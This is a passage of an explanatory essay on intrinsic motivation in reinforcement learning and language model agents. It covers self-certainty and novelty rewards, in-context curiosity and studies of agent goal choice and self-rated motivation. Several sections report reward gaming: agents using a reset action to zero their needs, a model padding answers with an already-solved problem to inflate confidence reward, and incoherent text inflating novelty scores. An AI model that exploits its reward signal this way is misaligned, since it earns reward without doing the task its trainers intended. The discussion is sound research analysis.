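The other three terms are extrinsic on that definition, because they depend on what kind of event occurs. If we swapped the names for putting something down and opening a door, the agent would earn 0.24 for opening its first door instead of 0.10. If all three needs had the same weight and relief, the agent would earn the same for the first event of each kind, and swapping names would make no difference. That would be closer to a reward for novelty, although the designer would still have chosen which kinds of event to include.

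By Baldassarre's criteria, even the term for new views falls outside the core class, because it relies on a list of past views rather than a measure of what a network has learned. On the continuum of Singh and colleagues, picking up the key is closer to success than seeing a new view. But Metoyer selected the reward as a whole because it helped agents learn the puzzles, so all four terms were there for the same reason.

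### An action that resets every need

Metoyer also trained agents with the winner of the guided search after adding an action that reset all their needs to zero. Using it at the start of an episode earned 0.64, the entire starting drive. The agents could still have solved the puzzle after using it once, but their average success rate on the first training puzzle was 0.136, compared with 0.829 without the reset action and 0.286 for agents with only the task reward. The number of runs that solved the puzzle fell from 20 without the reset action to 4 with it.

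The same thing had happened with the hand-wired reward. Agents solved the first training puzzle in 71 of 80 runs without a reset action and in 2 of 80 with one. They solved an easier version of the unseen puzzle in all 20 runs without a reset action and in none of the 20 with one.

The agents had not found a better way to earn reward. With the hand-wired reward, an agent that didn't solve the puzzle could earn at most 0.75 per episode, its starting drive. For 200 layouts of the first puzzle, Metoyer found solutions that used one or two resets and earned at least 1.46. The trained agents earned about 0.7. They chose their actions almost at random, and in two of the four versions they pressed the reset less often than a random agent would.

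Frequent resets probably stopped the needs from guiding the agent. Once a need is at zero, picking up the key or opening the door relieves almost nothing, so the agent gets little reward for progress. Losing this guidance can't be the whole explanation, because agents with no needs at all did better. Penalizing each reset solved the problem when the penalty was large enough. Agents solved the first puzzle in 3 of 20 runs with a penalty of 0.01 per press, and in all 20 with a penalty of 0.1.

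Metoyer concludes that a search can select only against failures that occur in its test environments, and recommends that these include likely exploits such as a reset. Curiosity has a similar weakness. If a robot with a count bonus could erase its counts, it would earn the full bonus again in rooms it had already visited.

### Why a reward is there and what it responds to

Metoyer selected the needs because they helped agents solve puzzles, but the agents' reward depended only on need levels. When the reset action gave the agents another way to lower those levels, they stopped solving the puzzle but kept receiving reward. The noisy-TV problem is a similar failure of prediction-error bonuses.

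Rewards installed for the same purpose can also respond to different things. Both of Metoyer's searches selected rewards for fast learning on the same two puzzles, and tests on those puzzles found no advantage for either selected reward. Yet the one from the guided search rewarded putting something down more than any other event, while the one from the random search slightly penalised it. Conversely, rewards installed for different purposes can be equal at every step, as in the earlier example of rewards for photographing each room and for visiting each room.

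Purpose alone therefore can't separate intrinsic from extrinsic motivation. If serving another end made a motive extrinsic, every motive that evolution favoured would be extrinsic, including the ones that psychologists introduced the word "intrinsic" to describe. The information-content definition avoids this problem because it depends only on what the reward responds to. Baldassarre's definition also refers to function, but it distinguishes motives by which ends they serve, so an intrinsic motive can still serve an end.

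A designer's purpose still helps predict what they will do next. A designer who added curiosity to get more cans will probably reduce the curiosity bonus once the robot knows the building, while one who wanted a curious robot is more likely to take it to another building.

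## Do language model agents have intrinsic motivation?

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. In a language model agent, some of that text consists of actions, such as commands to a computer, and the results come back to the model as more text.

"Motivation" in a language model agent can mean a reward used in training, a motive that influences the agent's choices at run time, or the model's self-report when someone asks how motivated it is. Having one doesn't imply having the others. Training usually ends before people start using a model, so a model rewarded for curiosity in training no longer receives that reward afterwards. A model can also write that a task fascinates it without ever having received a reward for learning.

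### Confidence as the only reward

Engineers often train language models to reason by giving them maths problems with known answers. In a common method, the model writes several responses to each problem, and a program rewards those that reach the known answer. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, removed the answer key. Their method, INTUITOR, rewards each response for the model's confidence while writing it, which they call self-certainty:

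self-certainty = (1/T) Σ D(U‖pₜ)

T is the number of tokens in the response, pₜ is the model's set of probabilities for the token at position t, U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, a position scores 0 if the model gives them even odds, 0.74 bits if the odds are 90 to 10, and 2.33 bits if they are 99 to 1. The score is the same whether or not the favoured token leads to the right answer.

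Zhao and colleagues trained two small models on 7,500 maths problems. The table shows the percentage of test questions that the larger model, with 3 billion parameters, answered correctly. In one comparison, the model was rewarded for whichever answer was most common among its own responses.

| Reward in training | School maths | Harder maths | Writing code | Predicting the output of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
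| No further training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Matching the answer key | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Matching its most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding the model for self-certainty worked nearly as well on maths as rewarding it for matching the answer key, and better on code, although the training problems included no code. The self-certainty reward contained no information about which answers were right, so the improvement must have come from better use of what the model already knew. The smaller model's score on school maths rose from 0.2 to 71.1 per cent, but much of that gain probably came from learning to give a proper reply, because before training it had answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense.

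### When confidence stops helping

In one test, Zhao and colleagues rewarded a model for self-certainty, which they calculated with a fixed copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the model in training learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answers. A solved problem is presumably easy to predict, so adding one raises the average confidence per token. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the current version of the model calculated the reward.

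Performance also collapsed with rewards for low entropy, with random rewards, and with training that increased self-certainty directly instead of comparing responses. Self-certainty resembles the reward that keeps a robot at a blank wall, since the easiest way for the model to be certain is to write something predictable.

Researchers disagree about whether to reward certainty, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026). Some argue that models already contain most of the knowledge they need and make mistakes because their probability is spread across several answers, so training should reduce their entropy. Others argue that reducing entropy makes a model settle too early on familiar methods. The survey cites evidence that the benefit of internal feedback depends on the model's initial entropy. It also reports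 that some models improved at maths even with spurious rewards, apparently because training brought out patterns they had already learned. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that a model has discovered anything.

### Bonuses for unfamiliar answers

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, kept the answer key and added a bonus for uncertainty. The first version of the bonus is the average surprise of the tokens in a response:

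B = −(1/T) Σ log p(token t)

Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, is e raised to this power. The total reward is

r + ω·min(|r|/κ, αB)

where r is the reward for correctness and α scales the bonus. The weight ω shrinks during training, and κ limits the bonus to a fraction of r. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer −1, with ω and α equal to 1 and κ equal to 2.

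| Response | Average surprise | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right and familiar | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Right and unfamiliar | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Wrong and familiar | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Wrong and unfamiliar | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Wrong and incoherent | 3.0 | −0.5 |

The bonus favours unusual solutions that work and penalises confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. Without the limit, the incoherent response would receive 2, more than any right answer in the table.

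The second version needs another network, which predicts how much reward a partly written response will earn. Engineers call this network a critic, though Barto uses that word for whatever computes the reward. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several outputs, trained each on a different sample of past responses, and used the standard deviation of their predictions as the bonus. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, this bonus approximates a count bonus. They had also tried counting similar responses directly, but most responses fell into the same few groups.

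Training with this method gave scores about 3 points higher on AIME, a difficult maths competition, than training with the answer key alone. Dai and colleagues also found that during ordinary training the model's confidence gradually became less related to whether its answers were correct, and that the perplexity bonus reduced this effect.

However, unfamiliar wording doesn't necessarily express an unfamiliar idea. *SAGE* (2026) reports that surprise mostly identifies rare phrases and uncommon numbers, while entropy is high where a solution could continue in several ways.

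*Navigate the Unknown* (2025) describes IMAGINE, a system that uses random network distillation to give each response a single novelty reward. It scores whole responses because treating every token as a new state would produce hundreds of overlapping states of different lengths from one answer. According to Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, only responses with wrong answers receive this reward, and incoherent text can inflate novelty scores. This resembles the noisy-TV problem, except that the model produces the noise.

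### Training without a reward

In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first trained a model without rewards, then rewarded it for correct answers. In the first stage, the model wrote answers to problems and trained on all of them as if they were equally good. The researchers compare this method to experiments by Blodgett and Tolman, in which rats that had wandered through a maze without food improved abruptly once food appeared.

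Six models took six maths tests. The unrewarded stage raised their average scores by 2.4 to 12.9 points. After the rewarded stage, they finished 0.4 to 3.1 points ahead of models that had received rewards throughout. Five more correct answers on two short competition tests accounted for 2.5 of the 3.1 points in the largest lead.

The term "exploration" fits this stage only loosely. The rats saw the maze, but on the maths tasks the models saw only their own answers to problems the researchers had picked. Treating every response as equally good also gives the model no reason to seek one response over another. The proof that the method helps assumes that the model already favours better tokens more than a reference version does. The results are evidence that models can improve without rewards, but not that they have a motive to explore.

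### The model's output or the world's response?

Zhao and colleagues call self-certainty intrinsic because the model generates it. That alone would make it only internal, but it also fits the information-content definition because its formula uses probabilities and ignores what the tokens mean. The numbers that identify tokens are arbitrary, so a model trained on consistently renumbered text should have the same self-certainty. The perplexity bonus passes the relabelling test for the same reason. Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition allows comparisons between internal signals, so a reward can qualify even if it depends only on the model's own output.

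Neither reward measures what the model has learned about anything outside itself. A model can be certain of a false theorem and uncertain how to phrase a true one. In the maths experiments, the only outside feedback is a grade based on the answer key. Self-certainty and perplexity don't depend on that grade, and IMAGINE's novelty score measures only how unusual the text is. Critic disagreement does depend on it, because the critics learn from past grades and tend to disagree about kinds of response that have rarely been graded.

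Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that a signal about the model's own output isn't curiosity. They give CDE as an example, though they discuss only its perplexity bonus. Their standard for curiosity consists of five commitments, and they propose behavioural tests for the first four. The standard draws heavily on earlier work by Schmidhuber, who is one of the authors.

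| Commitment | What the agent has to do | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Predict how the world will respond to its actions | Ask for a prediction before each action and compare it with the result |
| Update from interaction | Improve those predictions during the task because of what it observes | Compare its errors on new cases with those of an agent that did not get the observations |
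| Act to learn | Choose actions partly for how much they should improve its predictions | Offer actions of similar value for the task and see whether it picks the more informative one, and whether it stops when the intrinsic signal is off |
| Retain the improvement | Keep what it learned after the text it learned from is gone | Clear the recent text but keep the agent's stored memory, then clear both; accuracy should survive only the first |
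| Choose what to investigate | Decide for itself what to predict | None |

An agent that meets the first four criteria has "task-driven" curiosity. The fifth applies to open-ended work, where nobody has specified the problem.

They illustrate the difference with an agent investigating a new material. It could generate many hypotheses, test them in any order and add the failures to its notes. A curious agent would instead work out what each hypothesis predicts, run the experiment that best distinguishes them, and use the result to choose the next experiment.

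Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that current agents "explore stochastically", like the first agent. Some systems store notes on past failures or a library of useful programs, but don't choose actions in order to improve their predictions. Others, such as AlphaEvolve and The AI Scientist, do impressive research, but on problems that people have set. Amayuelas and colleagues apply this conclusion only to systems whose design they can inspect. If a large network had learned to do something equivalent to curiosity internally, inspecting its design would not reveal it, so for such systems they conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity.

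The test for acting to learn could miss some curious agents. If engineers reward an agent for information in training and then switch the reward off, the agent may keep choosing informative actions. It has then learned to seek information, but there is no longer a signal whose removal would stop it. The commitment to retain what was learned also seems to concern memory more than motivation, since a person with amnesia can badly want to know what is in a box and forget the answer an hour later.

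### Systems that come closer

Amayuelas and colleagues describe two language model systems that choose actions according to expected learning. One of them, WorldLLM, keeps a set of hypotheses in ordinary language about how an environment responds. It acts, compares the results with its predictions, and has a language model revise the hypotheses, without changing the model's weights. It receives no task reward and chooses actions using signals from its own predictions. Prediction error worked best as a signal, and learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate.

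AutoDiscovery looks for findings in existing datasets. It prompts a language model to rate its confidence in a hypothesis before and after the system tests that hypothesis on the data. The change in confidence is the reward for a search through a branching tree of hypotheses, so the system searches more in branches where results have changed the model's confidence.

Under the information-content definition, both systems have an intrinsic motive at run time, because what they do next depends on comparing expectations with observations. The motive comes from the design of the whole system, of which the language model is one part, so the same model in an ordinary chat program would not have it. Neither system fully meets the fifth commitment, since people defined WorldLLM's space of hypotheses and chose AutoDiscovery's datasets. MAGELLAN's language model agent practised the goals on which it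 was improving, but it also depended on people, because its engineers supplied the list of goals.

### Learning within the context window

A language model can learn without any change to its weights. If its context window (the text it can take into account at once) contains the results of ten experiments, it will often predict the eleventh better than it predicted the first. Some researchers interpret this as a form of Bayesian inference. On this view, an ordinary language model agent already has a model of its environment and updates it as it works.

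Amayuelas and colleagues accept that in-context learning can meet the first two commitments. They argue that it doesn't by itself meet the third, because better predictions don't make an agent choose actions for the sake of learning. It doesn't meet the fourth because the improvement disappears when the text leaves the context window.

They also stress that the model is a fixed function and only its input changes. This point is weaker because a robot with a count bonus also runs fixed code, and only its stored counts change. The third commitment is the important one for motivation.

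Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, tested whether learning in context could supply the missing motive. They used a frozen network that learns in context to calculate rewards, and trained a separate policy to maximise them. One reward compares how well the network predicts later observations with and without the observation at step t:

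rₜ = Σ [log p(later observation | everything before it) − log p(later observation | everything before it except observation t)]

The sum covers every observation from step t + 1 to the end of the episode. At screen C, which always shows the same unknown digit, the first look earns 1 bit if the agent looks again later, because the second look would otherwise have been a surprise. Further looks earn nothing. Looking at the coin on screen B never earns anything, because one toss doesn't help to predict another. If the agent looks at C only once, it earns nothing even though it has learned the digit, because there is no later look at C to predict.

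The reward can also be too high. Suppose a marker moves one place left or right at random at each step, and the agent already knows this rule. If the agent misses one position, the next could be any of three places, with an entropy of 1.5 bits. If it sees every position, the entropy is 1 bit. The agent therefore earns half a bit for each observation, although it learns nothing new about how the marker moves.

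Elmoznino and colleagues prove that this kind of difficulty is general. When the state of the world carries over from one step to the next and outcomes are partly random, no reward based on a finite number of the network's predictions matches the information gain in every environment. But when each result depends only on the latest action and the fixed rules, as in a series of separate experiments, their reward approaches the information gain as the series gets longer.

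The experiments covered three problems of this second kind: measuring an unknown function, breaking a code in the game Mastermind, and working out how potions transform stones. When results were free of noise, a reward for surprise also worked well in Mastermind and the potion game. With noise, policies trained on surprise did worse than random choice, while those trained on the new reward still did well. On the unknown function, policies trained on the new reward did as well as those trained on a reward for the task itself.

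These experiments show that in-context learning can support curiosity if engineers add a reward for it, but not that ordinary language models have such a motive. The networks had practised on many problems of the same type, and Elmoznino and colleagues note that general language models are often poorly calibrated. Acting on a computer also falls outside the favourable case, because actions such as deleting a file affect later steps.

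### Answers left unopened

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested what agents do with useful information they didn't expect. They placed complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks. In two, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In the third, AppWorld, it was a command described as returning the complete solution. The table gives the range across three models: gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a specially trained version of Command A Reasoning.

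| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw that a solution existed | Runs in which it opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks in apps) | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

The agents seem to have ignored the solution because they paid it too little attention, not because they suspected a trap or thought that using it was cheating. Engländer and colleagues used a language model to check the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 in runs where they ignored a solution. It found no case of suspicion, and the agents stated a preference for working independently in at most 5 per cent of these runs on any benchmark. On SWE-Bench Verified, they never mentioned the solution in more than 96 per cent of these runs. Written reasoning may leave things out, but other results also suggest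 inattention. On Terminal-Bench, asking gpt-oss-120b to reflect when the solution file appeared raised its use of the file from 37 to 53 per cent, and telling it to run the file raised this to 95 per cent.

The same model also used the solution more often when it reasoned more, in 11 per cent of Terminal-Bench runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 37 per cent at its highest. Giving agents a dedicated tool for editing files made them less likely to use the solution. Three attempts to train the behaviour failed.

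An agent doesn't need intrinsic motivation to open a solution file, because the file helps it finish its task. Berlyne classed looking for information to solve a practical problem as extrinsic. Engländer and colleagues say that agents lack "environmental curiosity", but their experiment shows that these agents often fail to notice what is relevant, which would hold back an agent whether or not it was curious. A test of intrinsic motivation would offer information that is of no use for the task.

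### Choosing what to learn

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, gave models more freedom. They compared five models, with 50 runs each, to 175 people who had played the same game. In each of 144 rounds, the player chose one of six potions to brew, guessed its recipe of two or four ingredients, and found out whether the guess was right. A surprise test at the end covered all six potions. The people received no extra pay or course credit for learning recipes, so Molinaro and colleagues consider the people's efforts largely intrinsically motivated.

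People guessed correctly in 40 per cent of rounds and scored 64 per cent on the same potions in the final test. They typically worked out the recipes one at a time and then rehearsed them. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B were right more often than people during the game but scored lower on the test, because they tended to keep brewing a potion they had already solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, did worse than people during the game. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly every recipe, and its choices were the most like people's, though they varied less.

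An agent motivated by its own progress would leave a potion once it had mastered the recipe. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B behaved more like agents that earn a reward for each success, although they received no points. Gemini's behaviour is consistent with a motive to learn, but it may just have inferred that the game was about learning all the recipes. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Prompting it to think step by step reduced the drop in its test score but barely changed which potions it chose.

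The models' choices also changed little when the names of the potions and ingredients were replaced with invented words, so they did not depend much on the game's theme. Molinaro and colleagues warn against assuming that language models share people's sense of what is worth pursuing, an assumption behind systems such as OMNI.

### Asking models how motivated they are

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and three smaller models to rate their motivation for 1,305 tasks from 0 to 100. The ratings were consistent, with an average correlation of 0.88 when the models were asked twice. Coding tasks tended to score high, and repetitive tasks such as counting to a billion scored low.

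The ratings also predicted behaviour to some extent. They correlated with the quality of the finished work, as judged by another language model, at between 0.33 and 0.41. In separate sessions, the models chose between two tasks, and when a model picked the same task twice, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the other.

Nahum and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they had motivation, but don't claim that the models have any inner experience of it. Task difficulty could explain the correlations more simply. Some tasks, such as those involving physical actions, were beyond a language model's abilities, and a model may give such tasks low ratings, avoid them and do them badly because they are difficult.

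The researchers also added sentences to the tasks. Telling a model that its effort would make no difference lowered both its rating and the quality of its work. Promising it $1,000 raised its rating but did not reliably improve its work. The models had no use for the money, so the promise could affect them only as text.

In a survey of 162 people, half rated how motivated a typical person would be to do 60 of the tasks, and the other half rated a typical AI system. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with the ratings for a typical person and at 0.39 with those for a typical AI system. Participants expected people, but not AI systems, to be keen to volunteer at an animal shelter. The models also reported high motivation to do this, although they can't. They may have learned from human writing how people talk about such work.

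Even if the ratings reflect something that guides the models' choices, they don't show whether it is intrinsic. The models' ratings of interest, challenge and value rose and fell together. The choice experiment can't separate these motives either, because the models had to pick one of two assigned tasks. Psychologists usually test for intrinsic motivation by watching what people do when they believe the work is over, but these models stop when the task ends.
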